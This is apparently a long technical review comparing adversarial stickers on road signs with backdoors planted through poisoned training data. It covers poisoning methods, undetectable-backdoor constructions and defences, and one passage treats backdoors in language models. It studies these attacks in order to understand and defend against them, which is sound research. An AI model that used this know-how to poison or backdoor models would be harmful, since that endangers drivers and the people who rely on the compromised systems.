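# Adversarial Stickers on Road Signs and How They Differ from Planted Backdoors

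## How cars read road signs, and two ways to make them misread

Road-sign recognition software finds traffic signs in camera images and identifies their type. In 2017, two research groups each made such software mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers, arranged to look like graffiti, on a real stop sign, and their recogniser labelled it Speed Limit 45. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) photographed a stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note stuck to it, and their recogniser labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

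The two mistakes look alike but have different causes. Eykholt and colleagues trained their recogniser without tampering, then used a computer to search for a sticker pattern that exploited a weakness nobody had planted. This is an evasion attack. Gu and colleagues planted a backdoor by adding pictures of stop signs bearing a yellow square, labelled "speed limit", to the training images. Their recogniser learned the mistake along with everything else, so they could trigger it with a yellow square and didn't need to search for a pattern.

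### From the camera to the dashboard

A camera, usually behind the windscreen, sends a stream of frames to a detector, a model that takes in the full scene, draws a box around each sign and labels it. Some detectors, such as YOLO, do this in one pass and are fast. Others, such as Faster R-CNN, which Gu and colleagues used, work in two stages. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that might contain an object, then classifies each region as a type of sign or as no sign.

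A classifier assigns one label to an image already cropped to the sign, so something else must do the cropping. Eykholt and colleagues attacked classifiers and controlled the crop by hand. The system then shrinks the crop to a fixed size, which is 32 by 32 pixels in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019). At that size, one pixel spans a little over two centimetres of a 76-centimetre stop sign, so any fine detail in a sticker is lost before the image reaches the classifier.

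Either kind of model scores every sign type it was trained to recognize, and the type with the highest score becomes the label. The 95% in the Post-it example is one of these scores. That detector had only three categories (stop, speed limit and warning), so its label didn't include a specific speed.

A car films a sign many times as it approaches, so the software also needs a rule for combining frames. Manufacturers keep their code closed, so Eykholt and colleagues had to guess the rule. They expected a vehicle to classify every few frames and take a majority vote. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) later found in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* that production cars commonly keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed its position. The researchers call this design spatial memorization.

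A driver-assistance system may only show the speed limit or stop sign on the dashboard, and the driver can look at the road and overrule it. More automated cars try to act on what they read, and Wang and colleagues give Tesla as an example. Møgelmose, Moeslund and Trivedi (2012) described speed-limit detection as a feature of top-of-the-line models. More recently, Wang and colleagues checked websites and manuals for the 15 car brands that sold best in the United States in 2023 and found direct evidence of sign-reading cameras for at least 13.

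### How a recogniser learns

Nearly all the recognisers in this research are neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation that turns pixel values into scores, and the adjustable numbers in it, often millions of them, are its weights. Training sets the weights. The developer supplies images with their correct labels and a loss, which is a number that grows as the network's answers move away from those labels. Gu and colleagues write the aim as

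$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_i L\big(F_\Theta(x_i), z_i\big)$$

where $F_\Theta$ is the network with weights $\Theta$, $x_i$ is a training image, $z_i$ is its label and $L$ is the loss. Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network. In practice the training program computes the gradient, which gives for every weight the direction and strength with which a small nudge would change the loss. It moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

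An attacker can use the same arithmetic to design a sticker. The attacker keeps the weights fixed, chooses a wrong label $y^*$, and computes the gradient with respect to the sticker's pixels. Adjusting the pixels in small repeated steps then produces a pattern $\delta$ for which the network assigns $y^*$ to the altered image $x + \delta$. RP2, the algorithm behind the black and white stickers, is an elaborate version of this search. The Post-it attack changes the training data instead and leaves the note's pixels alone.

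Developers judge the finished model by its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images outside the training set that it labels correctly. Clean accuracy is a poor measure of a model's exposure to either attack. A model without a backdoor can score very well and still misread a sign that carries a computed sticker. In their work on backdoors, Gu and colleagues assume that a customer accepts a model only if its clean accuracy reaches some threshold, so passing that check is one of the attacker's two goals.

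Many of the images come from public collections. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, or GTSRB, holds more than 50,000 images in 43 classes. Each shows a single sign with a narrow border, which suits classifiers. Detectors need whole scenes, and *The German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark* has 900, each containing zero to six signs. The *LISA Traffic Sign Dataset* covers American roads, with 47 sign types and 7,855 annotations on 6,610 frames. Its smallest signs are 6 by 6 pixels.

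Researchers rarely use all of LISA, because some sign types hardly occur in it. Eykholt and colleagues kept the 17 most common types, while *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) gives 16 as the usual number. The usual classifier, LISA-CNN, is tiny by current standards, with three convolutional layers, which respond to local patterns in the image, and one layer that combines their output. Test sets can be tiny too. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* measured robustness to stop-sign attacks on 40 stop signs, so each sign accounts for 2.5 percentage points of the result. Models labelled "GTSRB" are not always trained only on German signs. Eykholt and colleagues had no German stop sign to put stickers on, so they replaced the German stop signs in the dataset with American ones from LISA.

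### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

The current reference for terms is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued in March 2025. It sorts attacks by the stage at which the attacker intervenes, the attacker's goal, and the attacker's access and knowledge. The attacks on the two stop signs have the same goal. Both are integrity violations, meaning that the system keeps running but gives the answer the attacker wants. They differ in the stage at which the attacker intervenes.

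An evasion attack alters the input to a trained, untampered model to cause an error. The altered input is called an adversarial example. An adversarial sticker is a printed patch with a pattern computed to make the model misread a sign. Digital attacks often make changes too faint for a person to notice. A camera would also miss a sticker that faint, so designers try to make stickers that are visible but don't look suspicious.

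Most adversarial examples are designed for one input. A universal perturbation is a single change that causes errors on many inputs, and its effects are the closest to those of a backdoor. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, call it a "ghost" backdoor that exists in a clean model. The attacker still has to use whatever pattern the model happens to be sensitive to, whereas someone who plants a backdoor can choose the trigger, such as a yellow note, a flower or a picture of a bomb.

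Vassilev and colleagues use "poisoning" for any interference at the training stage, including direct changes to the model. In its older, narrower sense, the word means corrupting the data from which a model learns. The narrower sense is more helpful for road signs because it distinguishes the corrupted data from the behaviour that may result. Poisoning in this sense need not involve a backdoor. An attacker may instead want to ruin a model's accuracy, or to make it misread one particular image.

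A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model before use that appears only when a trigger, a pattern chosen by the attacker, is present. (The NIST glossary calls the trigger a "backdoor pattern".) Somebody tampers with the model before it goes into the car, and somebody later, often much later, puts the trigger in front of the camera. Evasion requires only placing something in front of the camera, without tampering with the model. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) makes its main distinction between attacks that touch only the training data and backdoors, which need access both before and during use.

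Poisoned data is the best-known route to a backdoor, and perhaps the most insidious, since a developer who collects images from outside sources can follow an impeccable training procedure and still end up with a compromised model. There are other ways in. Gao and colleagues count six:

- tampering with the code of a machine-learning library
- training the model on a customer's behalf
- publishing a ready-made model for others to adapt
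- contributing bad data
- taking part in a training run shared among many users
- altering a model already in service

Someone who tampers with a library may never see the victim's data or know what kind of model will be trained. A malicious training contractor has the most control. Gu and colleagues assume the contractor can add images, change the training settings or even set the weights by hand, as long as the finished model has the structure the customer ordered and passes the accuracy check. Inspecting the training images would not reveal a backdoor written directly into the weights.

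### What the attacker knows and wants

A white-box attack uses knowledge of the model's internals, above all its weights, from which the attacker can compute gradients directly. A black-box attack does not use this knowledge. Biggio and Roli (2017) point out in *Wild Patterns* that even black-box attackers always know something about the model. For example, anybody attacking a sign recogniser knows that it takes in pixels and that its developers trained it on pictures of signs. Gray-box attacks cover the range between the two, such as when an attacker knows the type of network but not its weights.

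Black-box attackers have two main options. They can query the model many times and learn from its outputs, which is difficult if the model is inside a car. Or they can build or download a surrogate model that they can inspect, design the sticker against it, and hope the attack transfers, meaning that it also works on the target model. Wang and colleagues treat the surrogate method as the realistic threat to production cars, whose software is closed. These distinctions don't apply neatly to backdoors, where the attacker's position depends less on knowing the model than on having helped make it.

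A targeted attack forces one chosen wrong label, such as Speed Limit 45, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. Biggio and Roli complain that the literature uses "targeted" inconsistently. Some authors, including Goldblum and colleagues, call an attack targeted when it singles out particular inputs or victims, regardless of which wrong label results.

Attacks on detectors can have two further aims. A hiding attack stops the system from detecting a real sign, usually with a patch on the sign. An appearing attack makes the system detect a false sign, usually with a poster that covers or imitates a whole sign. Changing a label does a little of both, because a car that reads a stop sign as a speed limit misses the stop sign and detects a speed limit that doesn't exist.

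### Counting successes

The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attack has its intended effect. Eykholt and colleagues photograph the sign with and without stickers from the same distance and angle, and count only the positions from which the model reads the clean sign correctly. This excludes errors that would have happened without the stickers. For a backdoor, the natural extra control is to show the trigger to a model without the backdoor, since a note that covers part of a sign could cause some errors by itself. In its digit-recognition experiments, *BadNets* reports error on triggered images against the attacker's labels, so a low error there means that the attack worked.

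An attack's success rate depends on what counts as a trial, which may be a frame, a photograph or a whole drive past a sign. A rate for one is a poor guide to the others. Suppose a patch hides a sign in 90% of frames, the frames are independent, and the car examines 20 of them on its approach. If the car needs a majority of frames to register the sign, the patch will nearly always hide it. If one frame is enough, the patch has to work in all 20, which has a probability of $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. The one-frame rule also makes it easier to show the car a false sign. A poster that fools the detector in only 10% of frames would register on about 88% of drives. Neighbouring frames resemble each other, which pulls both figures back towards the per-frame rate, but the gap can remain wide. Eykholt and colleagues filmed from a moving car and scored the sampled frames, so they report a success rate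 per frame rather than per drive.

### Kinds of evidence

Mathematical proofs can show what an attacker can always do, or what no defender can rule out, for a whole class of models, including models nobody has built. But they apply only when their assumptions hold, and a car may not meet those assumptions.

Most of the literature consists of experiments on research models. In the easiest experiments, which are digital, the researcher pastes a sticker or trigger onto stored images and counts the errors. Running thousands of these trials is a good way to find out whether a given model has the weakness at all. Printing the pattern and photographing it on a real sign adds the effects of ink, glare, distance and angle, and filming from a moving car adds the changing view as the car approaches. These physical tests show whether the effect survives being captured by a camera, but not how a manufacturer's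 software would respond to it.

Finding out which attack is stronger requires testing both on the same kind of model and the same images. Comparing figures from two different papers isn't enough when the datasets, models and units all differ.

Only tests on production cars include every stage from the lens to the dashboard. But the researcher usually sees only the final display or the car's reaction, so when an attack fails, it can be hard to tell which stage stopped it. Reports from the road are evidence about whether such attacks happen outside research.

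Detection experiments test whether a defender can notice an attack. The result may depend on whether the defender can examine the incoming images, the training data or the model itself. It also matters whether the attacker knew about the defence. Vassilev and colleagues note that researchers have a history of testing defences against weak attacks, and that stronger attacks later broke those defences.

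## What theory says about stickers and backdoors

A model calculates its output from an image and a set of weights. Someone making a sticker searches for a change to the image, while someone planting a backdoor searches for weights that respond to a pattern chosen in advance.

### Two searches

Suppose the attacker has photographs $x_1, x_2, \dots$ of a stop sign and wants the label $y^*$, say Speed Limit 45. With the weights $\Theta$ fixed, the sticker is

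$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta \in \Delta} \sum_i L\big(F_\Theta(x_i + \delta),\, y^*\big)$$

where $\Delta$ is the set of changes that a printed sticker could make. There may be nothing in $\Delta$ that works.

For a backdoor, the attacker chooses a trigger $t$ and looks for weights

$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_i L\big(F_\Theta(x_i),\, z_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L\big(F_\Theta(x_j \oplus t),\, y^*\big)$$

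where $x_j \oplus t$ is an image with the trigger pasted on. The left-hand sum is ordinary training and keeps clean accuracy high. The right-hand sum teaches the backdoor, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. An attacker who poisons the training data never has to write this formula down. Mixing mislabelled images with yellow squares into an ordinary dataset produces the right-hand sum automatically, and the number of such images determines $\lambda$.

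*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) defines a backdoored model as one trained for both a main task and a hidden task. The tasks conflict wherever the trigger appears, so the trigger has to be rare in ordinary images. If the trigger were a yellow note and half of all real stop signs had one, no model could do both tasks well.

The same paper calls backdoors "weaker versions" of universal perturbations because the attacker must change the model as well as the input. That ranking leaves out the backdoor attacker's freedom to choose the pattern.

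### A linear example

A model with a single layer of weights shows where this freedom comes from. Its score is a weighted sum of pixel values, with a positive score meaning "speed limit" and a negative score meaning "stop". One stop sign scores −4. A sticker covers 50 of its pixels, each with a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, and changes each pixel's value by +1 or −1.

An attacker who knows the weights raises every pixel with a positive weight and lowers every pixel with a negative one. Each change adds 0.1 to the score, so all 50 add 5. The score goes from −4 to +1, and the model classifies the sign as a speed limit.

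An arbitrary pattern, such as a company logo, matches the signs of about half the weights, so most of its contributions cancel. The typical remainder is $0.1 \times \sqrt{50}$, or about 0.7 in either direction, so the score stays near −4.

Now suppose the attacker tampers with the model by adding 0.1 times the logo's pattern to the 50 weights. This increases the logo's effect on the score by $50 \times 0.1 \times 1 = 5$, to a total of about 5, which typically flips the label. If an image's pixels have a similar size but no relation to the logo, its score shifts by only about 0.7, which is rarely enough to change the label of a sign that scores −4.

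| On the stop sign | Score with honest weights | Score with tampered weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −4 | about −4 |
| Logo chosen in advance | about −4 | about +1 |
| Sticker computed from the honest weights | +1 | about +1 |

The bottom row shows that the computed sticker still works after the tampering, so the backdoor has added a weakness without removing the old one. The margins for the logo are thin because the stray shifts can cancel some of its effect. An attacker can widen them by adding 0.2 times the logo, which doubles its effect to about 10 and raises the stray shift on other images to only about 1.4.

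Both attacks depend on the number of pixels. The total effect of matched changes grows in proportion to the number $n$ of values changed, while that of unmatched changes grows only with $\sqrt{n}$. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values. If every weight had size 0.1, a matched change of 0.016 per value would add about 5, the same as the sticker's 50 changes of size 1. This is why a digital attack can be too faint to see, while a sticker, which is confined to a small area, needs strong contrast.

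### Where real networks differ

In the linear model, a pattern adds the same amount to every image's score, but in a real network its effect depends on the rest of the picture, because the layers between pixels and scores contain non-linear steps. The gradient that is right for one photograph of a stop sign may be wrong for another taken ten metres closer. A sticker designer therefore has to search for a pattern using many photographs, and the result is a compromise between them.

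Non-linearity also gives the backdoor attacker finer control. The tampered linear model would also add 5 to the score when the logo is on a yield sign. A deep network can learn to respond only to a combination, such as "yellow square and stop sign". It can also devote some of its capacity to the trigger, which makes the stray effect on clean images smaller than in the example. The attacker doesn't have to work out these weights by hand, because training finds them from examples.

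The toy tampering would be obvious to anyone who looked, because each of the 50 weights becomes 0, +0.2 or −0.2 and the non-zero ones trace out part of the logo. A deep network has no single weight per pixel to inspect, but an evasion-style search can still sometimes reveal the trigger. In *Adversarial examples are useful too!*, Borji (2020) planted a backdoor in a digit recogniser with a small C-shaped patch as the trigger, ran a standard adversarial search towards the attacker's label and averaged the resulting images. The patch was visible in the average, but these were simple handwritten digits, and fainter triggers gave much less clear results.

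### Too linear, or not linear enough?

Models without a planted backdoor are also sensitive to computed patterns. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the arithmetic of the linear example explains most of this sensitivity. Developers favour networks that behave almost linearly because they are easier to train, and in these networks small matched changes add up much as they do in the linear example.

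They tested this by treating the loss as if it were linear around each image. Their fast gradient sign method computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

$$\eta = \epsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(F_\Theta(x), y)\big)$$

For a truly linear classifier, this is the worst possible change of that size. One such classifier, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, got 1.6% wrong before the change and 99% wrong after it. The method also worked on a deeper network, which misread 89.4% of altered digits with an average confidence of 97.6%. A single linear step could not fool the network that often if the network's output curved sharply around every image.

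The contributions of random noise of the same size mostly cancel, as the logo's do in the toy example. Training on random noise does not protect a model from a pattern matched to its weights. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on digits with random noise added, and they still misread 86% to 90% of the adversarial digits.

The linear account also gives a reason why an attack designed for one network can work on others. If networks trained on similar data end up with similar weights, a pattern matched to one will partly match the others. Goodfellow and colleagues found that when a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. A third model, built to respond only to inputs near particular points, agreed with the deep network on 54.3% of the digits they both got wrong.

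The linear explanation fails if taken literally, though. Many networks are made of linear pieces joined at creases, so a program can count the creases between an image and its altered version. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) did this and found that the two usually lie on different pieces, with more creases in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. That is a little strong, because a function can cross many creases and keep roughly the same slope. The result does rule out the idea that an image and its adversarial version lie on the same linear piece, but it leaves open how much of the effect comes from accumulated small changes and how much from the creases.

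### Fragile features that predict the label

The linear account explains how a network can be sensitive, but not why training would make it sensitive to those particular patterns. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that the network learns the patterns because they help predict the label. Training rewards the use of any pattern that does so, including ones people don't notice.

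They define a feature $f$ as any number computed from an image, scaled to average zero over the data. For two classes with labels $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robust if it still agrees after an attacker has made the worst allowed change:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

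A useful feature that fails the robustness condition helps the model classify ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse its effect by altering the image. Ordinary training doesn't penalize the model for relying on such a feature, because the loss doesn't contain the worst-case term.

Their key experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They picked a new class at random for each photograph and altered the pixels imperceptibly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to that class. For example, a photograph might be classified as a cat while still looking like a dog to people. They then labelled every altered photograph with its new class, which made the whole set look mislabelled to a person, and trained a new model on it.

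The new model scored 63.3% on unaltered test photographs, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a model trained on the original data. The tiny alterations were supposed to be the only systematic connection between the pictures and their new labels, so the alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in real cats.

The alteration might also have added faint visible features of a cat. Gabriel Goh measured this possibility in *Robust Feature Leakage*, a published comment, and found that such visible, or robust, features could account for a small part of the accuracy. A second version of the experiment deals with this problem by moving every class to a fixed new label, for example all dogs to "cat". A model that learned from visible content would then call real dogs cats and do worse than chance on the test. The trained model scored 43.7%. I would put most weight on this score,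 even though it is the lower one, because leakage would reduce it.

In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh also objected to how Ilyas and colleagues define such features. A mixture of a robust useful feature and a fragile useless one can meet their definition without containing any hidden regularity. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, but answer that models trained on such mixtures would not have generalised to real photographs.

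More importantly, they accept that fragile features cause only some adversarial examples, since Preetum Nakkiran built others that teach a new model nothing useful and do not transfer to other models. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls the examples that fragile features don't cause "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one set of weights. An attacker who designs a sticker on a surrogate model has a chance of fooling a car's software if the sticker exploits regularities in road-sign images, but probably not if it exploits a quirk of the surrogate.

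Researchers still disagree about what the fragile features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small pieces of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose, rather than meaningless artefacts of the dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) applies a tougher standard, that a real feature should also support good representations outside ordinary supervised training, and concludes that the fragile features don't meet it.

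All of this evidence comes from faint changes spread over whole photographs of animals and objects, whereas a sticker on a road sign makes a large change in a small area. Since robustness is relative to the allowed changes $\Delta$, a feature that is robust to faint noise may not be robust to a black rectangle. A sticker might also work partly by imitating or covering something visible, such as the stroke of a digit. The theory makes it unsurprising that sign recognisers without planted backdoors have exploitable weaknesses, but it can't predict which stickers will work on them.

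### One pattern for many images

In the linear example, every computed sticker was universal because it added 5 to any image. Universality in real networks needs an explanation. It matters for road signs because even a sticker made for one sign has to work on all the different images a camera takes of that sign.

The usual explanation concerns the decision boundary, the surface in the space of all images where the network's label changes. Take an image at distance $r$ from this surface. If the surface is flat, a step parallel to it never reaches it, however long the step. If the surface bends back towards the image with curvature $\kappa$, a sideways step of length $s$ closes the gap by about $\kappa s^2/2$ and crosses after

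$$s \approx \sqrt{2r/\kappa}$$

Quadrupling the curvature of the decision boundary halves the step needed to cross it. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) reports that the boundaries of deep networks do bend in this way, and along the same directions for many different images, so one step in such a direction takes many images across the boundary at once. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) uses the same reasoning to show that curvature puts an upper limit on the distance to the boundary, and that universal perturbations must exist if images share these directions and limits.

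This account and that of Goodfellow and colleagues, who blamed too little curvature, seem to conflict but mostly explain different things. Near-linearity explains why a faint change made for one image works on that image, and shared curvature explains why one change can work on many. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) describes an earlier, intermediate account based on geometry, in which the shortest routes from different images to the boundary lie mostly within a small set of directions, so an algorithm can find one step that is roughly right for most images.

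In all of these accounts, the geometry of the trained network determines the direction, so the attacker cannot choose it. Planting a backdoor changes that geometry to suit a pattern the attacker has chosen.

### Is a trigger just another feature?

If a yellow square predicts "speed limit" in the training data, a network has no basis for treating it differently from a red octagon that predicts "stop". *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc et al., 2023) uses this observation to argue that, without assumptions about what natural images look like, no method can tell a planted trigger from a feature that was already in the data.

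They gave two examples from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In one, they pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats. Every poisoned image was plausible and correctly labelled, but models trained on them tended to answer "cat" whenever something wore a hat. In the other, they left the training set unchanged. Adding a tennis ball to a picture was enough to make a model answer "tennis ball", so a model trained on unaltered data already had something that worked like a trigger. *EX-RAY* (2021) adds that natural triggers can be small and planted ones large, so size doesn't distinguish them.

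It follows that every backdoor detector relies on an assumption, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it. Khaddaj and colleagues went on to propose an assumption that is harder to violate, because it is tied to the attack's success. They measure how much a model's output on images with feature $\phi$ depends on the number $k$ of training images that contain it. If $g_\phi(k)$ is the average output, the feature's strength is the effect of one more example:

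$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

For a planted trigger, $g_\phi(0)$ is low because a clean model ignores the pattern. With all the poisoned images included, $g_\phi$ is high, or the attack would have failed, so it must rise somewhere in between. The paper assumes that, at the point where the defender measures it, the trigger is stronger than any other feature that occurs in the same number of images. It proves that an exact search finds precisely the poisoned images if this assumption holds by a sufficient margin and a linear formula predicts well enough how the choice of training images affects the output.

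The exact search is too slow, so the researchers approximated it and tested the approximation against eight attacks on CIFAR-10. In one attack, a model trained on the poisoned data had 86.6% accuracy on clean images and 19.9% on images with the trigger. After they removed the 10% of training images that looked most suspicious and retrained, both figures were about 85%. The method required training 100,000 models for each attack, which limits it to small models and datasets.

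The assumption failed once. With 5% of the images poisoned, a random half of the dataset still contained so many triggers that one more made no difference. The climb had already happened at a smaller $k$, so the measured strength was close to zero. Measuring on random subsets of 30% restored the signal.

Khaddaj and colleagues are not very concerned about the opposite error, in which the method picks out a natural feature that is stronger than the trigger, because that feature would make an even better trigger. I think this error is more worrying for road signs. Khaddaj and colleagues note that a rare dog breed is a strong feature, since each extra picture helps a lot. A rare sign type should behave the same way. A defence that deletes the images behind the strongest feature could therefore delete the images of a warning sign that the car needs to recognise.

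### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Khaddaj and colleagues consider backdoors that enter through training data. An attacker who carries out the whole training process can hide a backdoor better. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that such an attacker can sometimes plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find.

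Their definition compares an honest training procedure, Train, which returns a classifier $h$, with a dishonest one, Backdoor, which returns a classifier $\tilde h$ and a secret key. Anybody with the key can take an input $x$ and produce a nearby input $x'$ that $\tilde h$ labels differently. The backdoor is undetectable if no program running in reasonable (polynomial) time can tell $\tilde h$ from $h$. "White-box" and "black-box" here describe the inspector, not the attacker. A black-box inspector can only submit inputs and look at the answers, while a white-box inspector sees all the weights and the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that the white-box guarantee is strictly stronger, since a white-box inspector can also run every black-box check.

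The black-box theorem covers every training procedure. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, as nearly all of cryptography does. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message but that anyone can check. The attacker builds a signature checker into the classifier and treats part of each input as a message and another part as its possible signature. The check fails on ordinary inputs, so the classifier returns its original label. If the check succeeds, it returns the attacker's label. Without the key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ. Seeing triggered examples doesn't help, because each signature is valid only for its own message.

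The white-box theorem is narrower and more surprising. It concerns random Fourier features, an older method that produces the classifier

$$h(x) = \mathrm{sgn}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\Big)$$

The vectors $g_i$ are drawn at random and then fixed, so training sets only the output weights $w_i$. The attacker follows the training procedure exactly but draws the $g_i$ from a rigged distribution, in which adding a secret vector to the input shifts the angle inside every cosine by about half a turn. This reverses the sign of every term, which flips the label. Distinguishing the rigged vectors from normally drawn ones would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard even for quantum computers. A similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units relies on a different hardness assumption.

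These theorems also have a consequence for stickers. Suppose a training method produced classifiers with no adversarial examples. A backdoored version of the method would produce classifiers that no efficient test could tell apart from the originals, yet every input would have an adversarial example close to it. So no efficient inspection of a finished model can, in general, certify that it is safe from small changes to its input. The user has to trust the training process or verify it, including its random numbers.

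### How far the theorems reach

Little of this transfers directly to the sign recognisers in the literature. The white-box proofs require a single hidden layer with random weights that are not trained afterwards. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that an inspector who knows the random distribution knows what weights without a backdoor should look like, and that the proof shows backdoored weights look the same. Even the small LISA-CNN has several layers, and training changes all of them.

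The signature construction applies to any model but is hard to use through a camera. The message is part of the image, so it changes with every frame, and a printed sticker can't carry a new signature for each one. Goldwasser and colleagues mention that error-correcting codes can make the construction less brittle. Codes would help correct errors in reading the signature, but the message would still have to stay the same across frames. An attacker could use a fixed printed password instead, which is easier to build but lacks the guarantee that onlookers can't copy it. The random-feature backdoor already has that problem because its trigger is one fixed vector. Anyone who sees an image before and after the trigger is added can subtract one from the other and reuse the result.

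Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, against the same construction, an attacker using ordinary evasion without the key can efficiently do better than one with the key. Goldwasser and colleagues had presented the key as an advantage because anyone can use natural adversarial examples, and those need larger changes. Their 2022 proof establishes only that the backdoor is undetectable, not that it is powerful.

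Bogdanov and colleagues then built a backdoor with both properties in deep networks. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish the tampered model from a clean one, and the key gives an advantage that grows exponentially with the amount of compression in the first layer. But that layer has to be a frozen random matrix that shrinks the input drastically, and the later layers must not magnify or flatten differences by much. The key also makes two very different inputs produce nearly the same output, whereas a stop sign attack needs two similar inputs to produce different outputs.

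Two other papers from 2026 target more ordinary image classifiers. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* adapts the ReLU construction to classifiers that are already trained. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* hides the trigger in a network's internal representation. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, the evidence for the latent-space method is that it withstands several known defences, which is weaker than a proof.

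Defenders have one theoretical advantage against backdoors planted through poisoned labels, as in *BadNets*. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that the trigger rule for such a backdoor can't be both easy to install and hard to reconstruct. If training on the attacker's labelled examples produces a model that recognises triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training procedure and learn the rule too.

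Kaneko demonstrated both cases in experiments with language models. When the secret rule depended on one position in a list of numbers, the attacker's models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions reached 85% to 93%. When the rule mixed all the positions with a random key, both sides stayed at about 50%, the level of chance. But the defender needs a representative set of triggered and untriggered examples with correct labels. A carmaker that doesn't know about the yellow square has no such set, and the theorem doesn't provide a way to get one.

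### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Since detecting a backdoor can be impossible, a defender might try to neutralise any backdoor without first finding it. A little retraining is not guaranteed to do this. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network so that it gives the same answers and further gradient training does not change it.

They also analysed smoothing, in which the defender adds random noise to an input many times and averages the answers. This removes the effect of any change much smaller than the noise, whether it comes from a backdoor or an evasion attack. The defender has to know roughly how large the change will be, and more noise lowers accuracy on clean inputs. A visible sticker is a large change, so smoothing is a poor defence against it.

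In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) argue that smoothing has a deeper problem because it assumes the model is correct on most inputs near the one in question. A malicious trainer can corrupt the model on all of those nearby inputs without noticeably reducing its overall accuracy. The researchers instead propose querying the model on inputs far from the original. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them.

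The method works when the correct answers follow a known kind of rule. If the rule is linear, then

$$f(x) = f(x+u) - f(u)$$

for any $u$. A defender who doesn't trust the model's answer at $x$ can choose a random $u$, ask about $x+u$ and $u$ instead, and subtract. The paper's construction chooses the query points so that each one, taken alone, looks like an ordinary draw from the data. The attacker can corrupt only a small share of ordinary inputs without ruining the model's accuracy, so most queries get honest answers, and combining many of them outweighs the rest. The defender never looks at the weights.

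The paper proves versions of this for labels that are close to linear or polynomial functions, and for a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. Road-sign labels have no known structure of this kind. Adding two photographs of signs pixel by pixel gives a blur, and the labels of the originals don't determine a correct label for it. The paper presents its results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could eventually work on real systems. To apply them to sign recognition, researchers would first have to find a rule that relates the label of one image to the labels of others.

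## Sticker experiments on research models

Theory can't predict which stickers will work, so researchers have had to test patterns by printing and photographing them. The earliest tests used ordinary pictures on office paper instead of road signs.

### From screen to paper

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) digitally altered ImageNet photographs to fool the Inception v3 classifier. They did not try to adapt the alterations to a camera. They printed the altered images, photographed the printouts with a phone, and used a program to crop the photographs exactly, guided by codes in the corners of each sheet. They then ran the cropped photographs through Inception v3.

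"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" measured how often printing and photographing an altered image undoes the attack. Among images that the classifier labels correctly before the alteration and wrongly after it, the destruction rate is the share that it labels correctly again once the altered images are printed and photographed. For the fast gradient sign method, with every pixel value moved by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, the rate was only 12.5%. The classifier misread almost two-thirds of the photographs of altered prints, compared with a fifth of the photographs of unaltered prints.

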